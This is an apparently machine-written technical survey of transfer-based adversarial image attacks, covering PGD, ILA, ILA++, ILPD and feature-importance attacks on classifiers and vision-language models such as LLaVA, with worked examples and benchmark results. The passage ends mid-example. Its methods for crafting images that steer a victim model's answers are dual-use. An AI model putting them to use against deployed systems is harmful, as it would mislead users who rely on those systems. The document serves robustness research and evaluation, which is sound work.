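# Feature, embedding and output losses for adversarial images that transfer between models

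## Where in a model an attack's loss can be measured

An adversarial image is a picture whose pixels someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it, while a person notices little or no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for a very small change that would produce a label they had chosen. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. On handwritten digits, faint adversarial changes reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, while much heavier random noise, which made the digits hard for a person to read, still left the classifier right about half the time.

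In the same experiments, images made to fool one network also fooled a fair share of other networks, including some that had a different number of layers, started from different weights, or were trained on a separate half of the data. Researchers call this transfer. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) described how an attacker can use it by training a substitute model, crafting an image on the substitute, and then presenting that image to the model under attack. The substitute is now usually called the surrogate, and the model under attack is called the victim. The attacker can inspect every number inside the surrogate and needs to know almost nothing about the victim, so keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect it.

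To craft the image, the attacker needs a loss, a single number computed inside the surrogate that tracks the attack's progress. The obvious choice is to compute it from the surrogate's final output, but the attacker can also use any of the intermediate results that lead to that output. Where the attacker measures the loss and what they aim for matter a lot, because an image that works perfectly on the surrogate may have no effect on the victim.

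### The budget and the search

The clean image is *x*, and the change made to it is *δ*. The perturbation budget *ε* is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) made this their default in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* after testing budgets from 2 to 64 on one model. They found that larger budgets made the image visibly worse, while the effect on the model's answer levelled off. Budgets differ between papers and sometimes within a single comparison. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at 2/255 with a rival at 16/255, a budget eight times as large.

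Attacks also differ in their goal. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), an untargeted attack maximises the loss between the model's output and the true answer, so any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack minimises the loss between the output and a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

For either goal the usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work repeats:

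$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

*L* is the loss, given the surrogate's weights *θ*, the current image and the label *y*. Its gradient has one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. Every value then moves by the same small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack flips the sign because it aims to lower its loss. The projection Π moves any value that has left the allowed set 𝒮 back to its edge. With a budget of 8, a value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

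A hundred such steps is a common choice. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a hundred steps of 1/255 with a budget of only 2/255 in some tests, so a pixel value can reach its limit in two steps, and the remaining steps mostly determine whether it ends up raised or lowered. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

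One finding by Mądry and colleagues matters for transfer, although they were studying a different question. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images from two small datasets. The searches ended at points far apart, with perturbations at nearly right angles to one another, but the final loss values were almost the same. If that holds for larger models too, many quite different perturbations have nearly the same loss on a surrogate, and that loss does not indicate which of them will work on other models. A better optimiser would not help much with this problem, but a different loss might.

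### An image's path through a vision-language model

For a classifier the chain is short to describe: pixels go in, layers of activations follow, and a score for each class comes out. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text and produces text, has more parts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole of it as

$$y = L_{\tau}\left(M_{\psi}(f_{\phi}(I)),\, T\right)$$

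where *I* is the image, *T* the prompt, *f* the vision encoder, *M* the projector and *L* the language model. LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is the standard specimen, and many attack papers use it as surrogate or victim.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces an image through LLaVA 1.5. The system crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The vision encoder, a transformer, turns each patch into a vector (a patch token) and adds one more vector, the class token, which comes to summarise the whole picture. The tokens exchange information in each layer of the encoder. **The activations of any middle layer** are the earliest practical place to measure a loss.

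LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. For each batch of *N* pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the *N* true pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* false ones. The image is represented in that comparison by a single vector, the class token after one more projection layer (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, 2023). **This final CLIP embedding** is the second place for a loss. It is convenient because sentences have embeddings in the same space, so an attacker can aim at either a picture or a text.

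LLaVA does not feed that vector to its language model. It uses **the patch tokens** from before or after the encoder's last layer, and a loss can be measured on them too. An attack on the CLIP embedding changes the patch tokens only indirectly, through the pixels that both depend on. Some evidence suggests that the useful detail is in the patches. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at and immediately around an object, about 33 of the 576, with an average token. LLaVA 1.5 then stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had named it. Replacing the tokens thought to carry information about the whole picture had this effect in only 5%, but there were just three of these tokens per image, so the comparison is uneven.

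The projector comes next and converts each patch token into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix; *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as a small multi-layer network. **The projector's output** is the next place for a loss. Its vectors, called visual tokens, do not correspond to actual words. They are placed in a sequence with the prompt's tokens, and the language model processes this sequence to produce its answer one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. **The probabilities of the answer's tokens** are the last place where a loss can be computed with gradients. A loss could also be computed at the language model's hidden layers, which lie between these two places, but this would take almost as much computation as a loss on the output.

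According to Neo and colleagues, the language model holds more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA 1.5 7B. An attack that uses an output loss has to run forwards and backwards through the whole language model at every step, while an attack that uses a loss in the encoder skips it. Zhao and colleagues needed between about 0.5 and 0.9 seconds per image to attack CLIP and similar encoders.

### Three losses

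The output loss for a targeted attack is the negative log-probability of the answer the attacker wants, summed over its tokens:

$$L_{\text{out}} = -\sum_{i} \log p\left(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x+\delta,\, T\right)$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises this loss. In an untargeted attack, *y* is the correct answer and the attacker maximises the loss instead. For a classifier, the sum has only one term, the log-probability of a class. A weakness of this loss is that it depends on the prompt *T*, so the image is fitted to a question as well as to a model. In tests by Mei and colleagues with a budget of 4/255, images optimised through the full model for captioning did little harm to question answering, and images optimised for question answering did little harm to captioning.

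A feature loss compares activations at some layer ℓ before the output:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = D\left(f_{\ell}(x+\delta),\, f_{\ell}(x)\right)$$

Here *D* measures difference, and the attacker maximises it. *D* could be a squared distance, but Mei and colleagues use the negative cosine similarity between clean and altered patch tokens, arguing that a squared distance may concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the projector hardly passes on. The formula contains no label or prompt, so the attacker pushes the internal representation away from its original value in whatever direction most easily increases *D*.

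An embedding-matching loss adds a destination:

$$L_{\text{emb}} = \cos\left(e(x+\delta),\, e_{\text{target}}\right)$$

The attacker maximises the similarity between the adversarial image's embedding and *e*<sub>target</sub>, the embedding of a chosen picture or sentence. The untargeted version instead minimises the similarity to *e*(*x*), the encoder's embedding of the clean image. This embedding loss could also be called a feature loss, since the encoder's final embedding is itself a layer before the VLM's output. Zhang and colleagues call both "encoder-based attacks" and contrast them with end-to-end attacks on the output.

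### A worked example in two dimensions

A simple example illustrates why matching an embedding might transfer better than attacking the output. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates and the clean image is at (−1, −1). A model reports the target when its score, a weighted sum of the two coordinates, is positive. The surrogate's weights are (1, 0), so only the first coordinate affects its score. The victim's weights are (0.6, 0.8).

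Changing the second coordinate doesn't help an output attack on the surrogate, so the attack raises only the first until the score turns positive, for example at (0.2, −1). A matching attack moves in a straight line toward a target embedding at (1, 1) and gets as far as (0.2, 0.2).

| Embedding | Surrogate's score | Victim's score | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image (−1, −1) | −1.00 | −1.40 | 0 |
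| After the output attack (0.2, −1) | 0.20 | −0.68 | 1.20 |
| After the matching attack (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1.70 |

The two attacks look equally successful on the surrogate, but only the matching attack fools the victim, and it moves the embedding 1.70 instead of 1.20. The extra distance explains only part of the difference. If the output attack had moved 1.70 in its own direction, it would have reached (0.70, −1), where the victim's score is still −0.38; it would need to move about 2.33 to succeed. But a matching attack stopped after 1.20 would be near (−0.15, −0.15) and would fool neither model. Real budgets limit changes to pixels, not embeddings, so experiments have to determine how much of this extra movement an attacker can achieve.

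The result also depends on the target point, here (1, 1), which has a positive score under both sets of weights. The embedding of a real picture of the target class should normally score positively under both too, because both models recognise the picture, and this is the intuition for using such an embedding. If the target point were (1, −1), the matching attack would move in the same direction as the output attack and fail on the victim for the same reason.

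The example's larger assumption is that the two models share one embedding space and differ only in how they score it. A victim with a different encoder would turn the altered pixels into a different vector, and the surrogate's (0.2, 0.2) would have no meaning in that victim's space. Zhang and colleagues split transfer into two conditions. The perturbation must change what the victim's encoder produces, which the example takes for granted, and that change must then survive the projector and the language model and alter the answer.

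Their comparison of importance maps, which rank the patches of an image by how much a model relies on them, shows how much that leaves out. They took the top fifth of patches from each of two models and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.156 between CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, another image-text encoder. Between the same CLIP encoder and the complete LLaVA 1.5 it was only 0.112, even though LLaVA is built on a CLIP ViT-L/14. Two random picks of a fifth would give about 0.11. These maps are only indirect evidence about attacks, but they suggest that even a shared encoder does not determine how the language model will use its tokens.

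### When surrogate and victim share an encoder

Many open VLMs share a vision encoder. Mei and colleagues say in *PA-Attack* that LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL each join a common kind of vision backbone, such as CLIP, to a different language model. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so anyone who downloads the public CLIP checkpoint has an exact copy of LLaVA's encoder.

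A test in which the attacker optimises an image on CLIP and then tries it on such a model therefore falls between white-box (everything known) and black-box (nothing known), and researchers call it grey-box. *InstructTA* (2023) defines this setting as knowing the victim's visual encoder but not its language model or instructions, and *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) uses the term for an attack with access only to image encoders. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the attacker's knowledge to the projector's design, but not its weights.

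In a grey-box test, the victim uses the same encoder that the attack was built on, so the first of the two conditions for transfer holds automatically. A high success rate then shows that the damage gets through the projector and the language model, but not whether the attack would work on a victim with an unfamiliar encoder. Zhang and colleagues object that most studies of encoder-based attacks rely on this shared encoder.

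The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" don't reliably show whether the surrogate and victim share an encoder. Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as black-box, while *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies it as grey-box. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 count as black-box and only 4 as grey-box. To interpret a transfer result, a reader has to check which encoders the surrogate and victim used. The victim's encoder is usually unknown for closed commercial models, so a hidden overlap is hard to rule out.

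### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong or, for a targeted attack, if it is the one the attacker chose. A vision-language model (VLM) answers in sentences, and two harmless captions of the same picture rarely match word for word. The evaluator therefore has to decide how different an answer must be, or how close to the target, for the attack to count as a success.

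For untargeted attacks, papers often report how far the model's ordinary performance falls, such as its accuracy on questions about images. Targeted attacks need a measure of how close the model's answer is to the target, and one option is the CLIP score. Zhao and colleagues embed the victim's answer and the target sentence with CLIP's text encoder and compute their similarity. Answers to unaltered images, which had nothing to do with the target, already scored between 0.39 and 0.46 on average, depending on the victim, so a score of 0.45 may represent no effect. These scores also can't be compared with CLIP scores between an image and a text. Pictures generated to match the target sentence scored only 0.26 to 0.31 against it with two CLIP models, which is lower than the scores for the unrelated answers.

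Keyword matching is a more concrete test, which an attack passes if the victim's description contains at least a given share of the keywords listed for the target image. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports results for the same attack at three thresholds. Against the most susceptible victim, 82% of images passed when a quarter of the keywords were required, 54% when half were required and 13% when all were required. The attack success rate in the same test was 95%.

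Rates of that last kind commonly come from a second language model used as a judge. It scores how similar the victim's answer is to a description of the target, and a score above some threshold counts as success. A judge can recognise a paraphrase that keyword matching would miss, but if the threshold is low, it may accept a caption that mentions a dog when the target is three dogs pulling a sledge. A success rate is hard to interpret without its criterion, and rates from papers with different criteria should not be ranked together.

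Chance can also raise an attack's measured success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studied text-only attacks that try to get language models to break their rules, found that a stricter success criterion can make the rate drop sharply because it removes prompts that had passed by luck. VLMs can also answer the same question about the same image differently from one run to the next, so a test that collects one answer per image will count some lucky answers as successful attacks.

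## The Intermediate Level Attack on image classifiers

Until about 2019, most attacks on image classifiers used the output loss, and their images nearly always worked better on the surrogate than on any other model. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the search exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks lack. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) first runs an output attack to find a direction. A second search then pushes the image as far as it can in that direction, measured at one middle layer of the surrogate. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2018 as *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*.

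Larger perturbations generally fool more models. The budget limits their size only in pixels, so two images within the same budget can change a middle layer by very different amounts. The attack needs a good direction as well as size, because random noise hardly affects a classifier. Huang and colleagues took the direction from an ordinary attack, because its images at least transfer far better than noise does.

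### Enlarging an attack at one layer

An ordinary attack first turns the clean image *x* into an adversarial image *x′*. If *F*<sub>ℓ</sub> gives the surrogate's activations at layer ℓ, the change that this attack caused there is

$$\Delta y' = F_\ell(x') - F_\ell(x)$$

and it serves as the guide. The second search goes back to the clean image and builds a new image *x″*, which changes the layer by Δ*y″* = *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x″*) − *F*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*x*). At each step it lowers the projection loss

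$$L_{\text{proj}} = -\,\Delta y'' \cdot \Delta y'$$

and clips the pixels back into the budget. The dot product measures how far the new change reaches along the guide (times the guide's length, which is fixed). A plain feature loss rewards any movement away from the clean activations, whereas this one rewards only movement along a direction that an output loss has already found.

The second variant, the flexible loss, separates size from direction and weighs them with a constant *α*:

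$$L_{\text{flex}} = -\,\alpha\,\frac{\lVert \Delta y'' \rVert}{\lVert \Delta y' \rVert} \;-\; \cos(\Delta y'', \Delta y')$$

Suppose the layer has only two activations and the ordinary attack changed them by (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The table compares that change with two others that the second search might reach. Each score is the flexible loss with its sign reversed, so a higher score is better for the attacker.

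| Change at the layer | Length | Reach along the guide | Score, *α* = 0.1 | Score, *α* = 1 | Score, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the guide itself | 5.00 | 5 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (8, 4) | 8.94 | 8 | 1.07 | 2.68 | 4.47 |
| (10, −5) | 11.18 | 2 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 4.65 |

Under the projection loss, (8, 4) scores highest because it reaches furthest along the guide, although it points about 27 degrees away from it. Under the flexible loss, any of the three can score highest, depending on *α*. With a small *α* the guide itself does, and with a large one the longest change does, even though it has little to do with the guide. In practice, the best *α* differed between victims and lowered their accuracy by only about one point more than the projection loss did. Huang and colleagues therefore treated the projection loss as the version that works without tuning, and later papers usually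 use "ILA" to mean this version.

### Transfer between four small classifiers

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and four convolutional networks that classified 94.6% to 95.6% of its test images correctly. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as victims. The budget was 0.015 of the pixel range, or about 4/255. To keep the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of the ordinary attack with 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 steps of ILA.

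The next table shows accuracy after attacks that used ResNet18 as the surrogate, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. I-FGSM is PGD started from the clean image. MI-FGSM adds momentum, which blends each gradient with those of earlier steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. It ran for longer, with 50 steps without ILA or 25 before ILA.

| Model attacked | I-FGSM, without → with ILA | MI-FGSM, without → with ILA | DeepFool, without → with ILA |
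|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (the surrogate) | 3.3% → 7.6% | 5.7% → 11.3% | 48.7% → 12.9% |
| SENet18 | 44.4% → 27.5% | 33.8% → 30.6% | 87.4% → 43.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% → 27.7% | 35.1% → 30.4% | 89.1% → 43.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% → 35.8% | 45.1% → 37.7% | 89.3% → 50.7% |

With I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, ILA made the images slightly less effective against the surrogate and more effective against every victim, as expected if the ordinary attack had overfitted. The gain was only 3 to 7 points with momentum, compared with 17 to 23 without it. Momentum already improves transfer, and the two techniques seem to overlap. DeepFool stops near the surrogate's decision boundary and its images barely transfer alone, but it still gave ILA a usable direction.

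Huang and colleagues also tested ILA on ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday photographs, with Inception-v3 as surrogate and a budget of 0.06. An attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step left Inception-v4 with 50.2% accuracy, and ILA lowered this to 26.7%. Starting from TAP, an earlier attack that increases the feature difference at all layers at once, ILA lowered the accuracy from 21.5% to 16.3%.

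### Choosing the layer without a victim

ILA's one important setting is the choice of layer. In ResNet18, the candidates ranged from the first convolution (layer 0) to the final linear layer (layer 6). Every intermediate layer produced images that transferred better than those from I-FGSM, and the best was layer 4, the output of the third of the network's four large blocks. Testing images on victim models to find the best layer would no longer be a pure transfer attack, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to identify it using only the surrogate.

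An attacker can choose ILA's target layer using a ratio called the disturbance, which is the size of ILA's change at a layer divided by the size of the ordinary attack's change at the same layer. The attacker runs ILA once for each candidate layer and plots the disturbance across the network each time. The plot has a peak when ILA targets an early or middle layer, because the ordinary attack left room for a larger change there, but not when it targets one of the last layers. The attacker then chooses the latest layer that still gives a peak, which for ResNet18 is layer 4.

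With I-FGSM as the ordinary attack, the rule found the best layer for nine of the twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. In the other three, all with GoogLeNet as surrogate, the layer it chose fell short of the best by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The largest shortfall with any attack was 7.3 points, also with GoogLeNet as surrogate. These figures slightly overstate how well the rule works, because Huang and colleagues tested it on the same four networks in which they had noticed the pattern.

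In a separate evaluation, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ILA and three other feature attacks at different depths of a residual network. The second of its four main stages always gave the best transfer, and the last stage did much worse than the earlier ones. This supports the general preference for middle layers, but the best depth was somewhat earlier than in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so finding it still requires a search around the middle of the network.

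### Why the last layer transfers worse

Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of transfer with depth to three effects. One is that the guide becomes more reliable in later layers, because the angle between the I-FGSM perturbation and the best transfer direction shrinks with depth. They define the best transfer direction as the perturbation that fools as many networks as possible in a large collection, and estimated it with a perturbation that fooled all four of their own networks.

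In one test, ILA used the four-network perturbation as its guide. Transfer improved a lot at early layers and little at late ones, as the explanation predicts. Some improvement was bound to happen because the better guide came from the same networks that were then attacked, so the evidence for the explanation is the difference between layers.

In the paper's appendix, when the guide came from single-step FGSM, a cruder attack, the rule selected the final linear layer for both ResNet18 and SENet18. No other layer beat it by more than 1.3 points on any victim. The advantage of a middle layer therefore disappeared when the guide was poor, which is also what one would expect if a poor guide is least reliable in the middle layers.

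The remaining two effects concern the shape of the decision boundary. Following a fixed direction treats the boundary as a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. This approximation improves with depth, because fewer nonlinear steps lie between a late layer and the output. Near the output, however, it fits the surrogate too closely, because the surrogate's boundary is exactly flat there. A majority vote of many networks would probably give a curved boundary, so the attack ends up crossing only the surrogate's.

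To test this last claim, Huang and colleagues added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18, with nonlinear activations after them in one version and without in the other. As they had predicted, transfer fell less sharply towards the end of the network in the version with activations, but it was also worse at earlier layers. The result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the test used one architecture and the extra activations change more than the flatness of the boundary.

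Zhao, Zhang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the last layer is too complex and too specific to one model, while middle layers hold more general features. Their own results show that this explanation is incomplete. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, AA, an attack that uses a plain feature distance and no output loss, fooled DenseNet121 on 61.8% of images, compared with 79.6% for ordinary PGD and 94.5% for ILA. They attribute the difference to the output loss that ILA includes through its guide. This suggests that measuring the loss at a middle layer helps an attacker who already has a good direction but does not provide that direction.

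### A guide drawn from the whole search

ILA keeps only the end point of the ordinary attack and throws away the steps that led to it. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, used all of them. For each step *t* they recorded the activations *h<sub>t</sub>* at the chosen layer and the surrogate's output loss *l<sub>t</sub>*. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the loss from the change in activations:

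$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{t} \left( w^{\top}(h_t - h_0) - l_t \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The fitted vector *w* replaces the guide, and the second search maximises the projection onto it as before. As *λ* grows, the direction of *w* approaches that of the sum of the recorded changes, each multiplied by its loss. Li, Guo and Chen used this limit in their main experiments, after scaling every change to length 1. If an early step points along (1, 0) with a loss of 2 and the final step along (0.6, 0.8) with a loss of 5, the guide is (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4), which is closer in direction to the early step than the final step is. If the sum includes only the final step, the method reduces to ILA.

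The best evidence for the overfitting account comes from varying how long the ordinary attack, I-FGSM, runs. The tests used CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and transferred images between two very different networks, VGG-19 and a wide ResNet. I-FGSM's own images transferred better the longer it ran. When those images were used as guides for ILA, transfer was best after about 10 steps of I-FGSM and got steadily worse after that. The later steps apparently fit the direction more closely to the surrogate, and ILA then magnifies that error.

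On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and ten other networks as victims, the average share of images that fooled a victim was as follows.

| Budget (share of the pixel range) | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with ILA | I-FGSM with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (about 8/255) | 25.25% | 56.45% | 60.42% |
| 0.05 (about 13/255) | 41.06% | 79.68% | 81.59% |
| 0.1 (about 26/255) | 55.34% | 94.89% | 95.08% |

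Most of the improvement comes from ILA, and the regression helps mainly when the budget is small. The journal version, *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022), reports similar results at 16/255, with 48.35% for I-FGSM, 87.45% with ILA and 88.57% with the regression, which it calls ILA++.

A stronger ordinary attack did not always make a better guide. At the smallest budget, momentum raised the ordinary attack's success rate from 25.25% to 34.85%, but ILA succeeded less often with the momentum guide (54.36%) than with the plain one (56.45%). Li, Guo and Chen reached 62.82% by using ten steps each from I-FGSM and PGD in the regression.

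### Perturbation decay, a single search

In both methods, the second search may drift away from the guide as long as its reach along the guide grows, like the change of (8, 4) in the example above. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, measured this drift in a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10. The cosine between the guide and the final change was about 0.90. Among changes that reached equally far along the guide, those that strayed more did less damage to the victim. ILA's change did less damage than a smaller one that pointed exactly along the guide. To simplify the analysis, they used a victim with the same early layers as the surrogate, so the measurement provides little evidence about drift between unrelated networks.

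Their alternative, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), needs only one search. Split the surrogate into *h*, the layers up to the chosen one, and *g*, the layers after it. The attacker maximises

$$L\left( g\left( h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\left( h(x+\delta) - h(x) \right) \right),\, y \right)$$

where *L* is the ordinary output loss for the true label *y* and *γ* is greater than 1. At every step the attack shrinks its own effect on the middle layer by a factor of *γ* and then asks whether the shrunken effect would still fool the rest of the network. With *γ* = 2, an image that changes the layer by (8, 4) has to succeed with (4, 2). The victim receives the full-strength image. In the surrogate's middle layer, the full change is *γ* times as long as the one that the search tested and points in exactly the same direction, so no drift can occur.

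ILPD makes it harder to sort attacks by where they measure the loss. It measures its loss at the output and uses the middle layer only to weaken the perturbation while crafting the attack.

On ImageNet at 8/255, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and 13 victims, ILPD had an average success rate of 57.06%, compared with 46.99% for ILA++ and 22.36% for I-FGSM. Vision transformers, which differ most from the surrogate, remained hard to fool. On ViT-B, the three rates were 20.42%, 13.76% and 4.42%. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the averages were 62.82%, 58.94% and 48.62%. The best *γ* was about 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, where 10 was the largest value in the main tests.

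Li and colleagues also looked for the source of the overfitting. Using ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they compared the surrogate's gradient with the victim's during an I-FGSM attack and found that the two pointed in increasingly different directions after the first few steps. They then replaced parts of the surrogate's gradient with the victim's. Transfer improved markedly when they replaced either the pattern of active neurons in the later layers or the gradient at the class scores.

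They suggest that the surrogate soon becomes far more wrong about the image than the victim is. Its gradient is then based on predictions that the victim does not share, and each further step widens the difference. Shrinking the features keeps the surrogate's predictions closer to the victim's, and ILPD's gradients stayed better aligned with the victim's, especially after the first 20 steps. The same reasoning applies to ILA, whose fixed guide approximates the gradient at the clean image, and it would explain why short runs make the best guides. But every pair of models in this experiment shared one architecture, and the analysis assumes that early layers are similar across models.

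The choice of layer mattered less for ILPD. Any of the first eleven positions in ResNet-50 gave an average above 53%, and even the first gave 53.12%, more than any competing method tested. This fits better with the idea that the benefit comes from keeping the attack away from the surrogate's most extreme predictions than with the idea that middle layers transfer well only because their features are especially general. If the second explanation were right, the first layer should have done much worse.

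### Comparisons with stronger baselines

The large gains in these papers come mostly from comparisons with plain I-FGSM, which transfers poorly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, TA-Bench, to check whether such gains remain when the baseline is better. Three of its four authors had also written the 2020 regression paper, so they were partly testing their own work. The benchmark used ten surrogates of different kinds, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

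ILA++ again lowered the victims' average accuracy the most, to 79.85%, compared with 82.10% for ILA and 91.58% for plain I-FGSM. Three other attacks on middle layers, TAP, NRDM and FDA, left accuracy between 91.25% and 94.72%, which is no real improvement on I-FGSM's output loss.

The next test used a stronger version of the ordinary attack, still with the output loss. At every step, it added noise to the image, dropped patches of the perturbation, and randomly resized and shifted the image. It also used a form of momentum. This attack alone brought average accuracy down to 42.42%, and adding ILA++ lowered it only to 41.50%. ILA++ still reduced accuracy by about 4 points with some surrogates, such as VGG-19 and Inception v3, but made the attack weaker with others. Random changes to the input and a middle-layer loss seem to reduce much of the same overfitting, so an attacker who already uses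 the first gains little on average from adding the second.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, report a finding that would explain why such random changes work. Shifting a perturbation by a few pixels relative to the image often stopped it from fooling even the surrogate. Attacks whose perturbations still worked after the shift also tended to transfer better.

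There is some evidence that ILPD can improve an attack that already uses augmentation. In the 2023 ILPD paper, random resizing and padding reached 46.88% alone and 63.23% with ILPD. However, this is only one kind of augmentation, and a much weaker baseline than TA-Bench's full combination.

In the most recent large comparison, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and usually ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates on three of their victim models. BFA is a newer method that weights features by their importance.

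| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum, output loss) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| ILA | 68.7% | 33.4% | 12.8% |
| Regression version (2020) | 63.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% |
| ILPD | 87.4% | 72.2% | 44.6% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |

Here ILA performs about as well as simple momentum, the regression version does worse than both, and ILPD remains competitive. The settings probably disadvantaged the older methods, because Wang and colleagues allowed untargeted attacks only 10 steps. Li, Guo and Chen ran ILA and their own method for 100 steps so that both would level off. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let each attack run until it converged and found that ILA beat momentum on all four undefended victim models, by 94.5% to 85.7% on DenseNet121 and by 38.3% to 31.4% on a vision transformer.

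## Attacks that weight features by importance

ILA takes its direction from an earlier attack, so it inherits that attack's overfitting. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) takes the direction from the clean image instead. Its Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) estimates how much each activation in a middle layer supports the true class and uses these estimates as weights in its loss. The attack weakens the features that support the true class and strengthens those that count against it.

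They argued that every classifier relies partly on features of the object, which other classifiers also use, and partly on noisy signals that only it has learned. An attack that maximises plain feature distance, such as NRDM, gains as much from disturbing the noisy signals as the object features, but disturbing those signals does not affect a victim model that never learned them.

### Weights from masked images

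The attacker first makes *N* copies of the clean image *x* and blacks out a random selection of pixels in each. For undefended victims, Wang, Guo and colleagues used 30 copies and gave each pixel a 30% chance of removal. For each copy, the attacker computes the gradient of the true class's logit (its score before the network turns scores into probabilities) with respect to the activations at layer ℓ. The weights are the sum of these gradients, scaled to length 1:

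$$w = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, l(x \odot M_n,\, y)}{\partial F_\ell(x \odot M_n)}$$

Here *l* is the logit of the true class *y*, *M<sub>n</sub>* is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the image pixel by pixel, and *C* is the length of the sum. The attacker computes the weights only once and then searches for the perturbation that minimises the weighted sum of features:

$$L_{\text{FIA}} = \sum_j w_j\, F_{\ell,j}(x+\delta)$$

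Suppose a layer has three features. One responds to a dog's ear, one to a texture that only the surrogate uses, and one to grass, which counts slightly against "dog". The gradients for four masked copies might be as follows.

| | Ear | Texture | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unmasked image | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient, masked copy 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, masked copy 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Gradient, masked copy 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
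| Gradient, masked copy 4 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of the four copies | 8 | 0 | −6 |
| Weight (sum divided by 10) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

If the clean activations are (5, 4, 1), the weighted sum is 3.4. Erasing the texture feature doesn't change the sum, so it doesn't help the attacker. Lowering the ear feature to 2 and raising the grass feature to 3 reduces the sum to −0.2. With the unmasked gradient as weights, the attacker would instead prefer to erase the texture, which would lower the sum from 21 to 9. Changing the ear and grass features would lower it only to 13.

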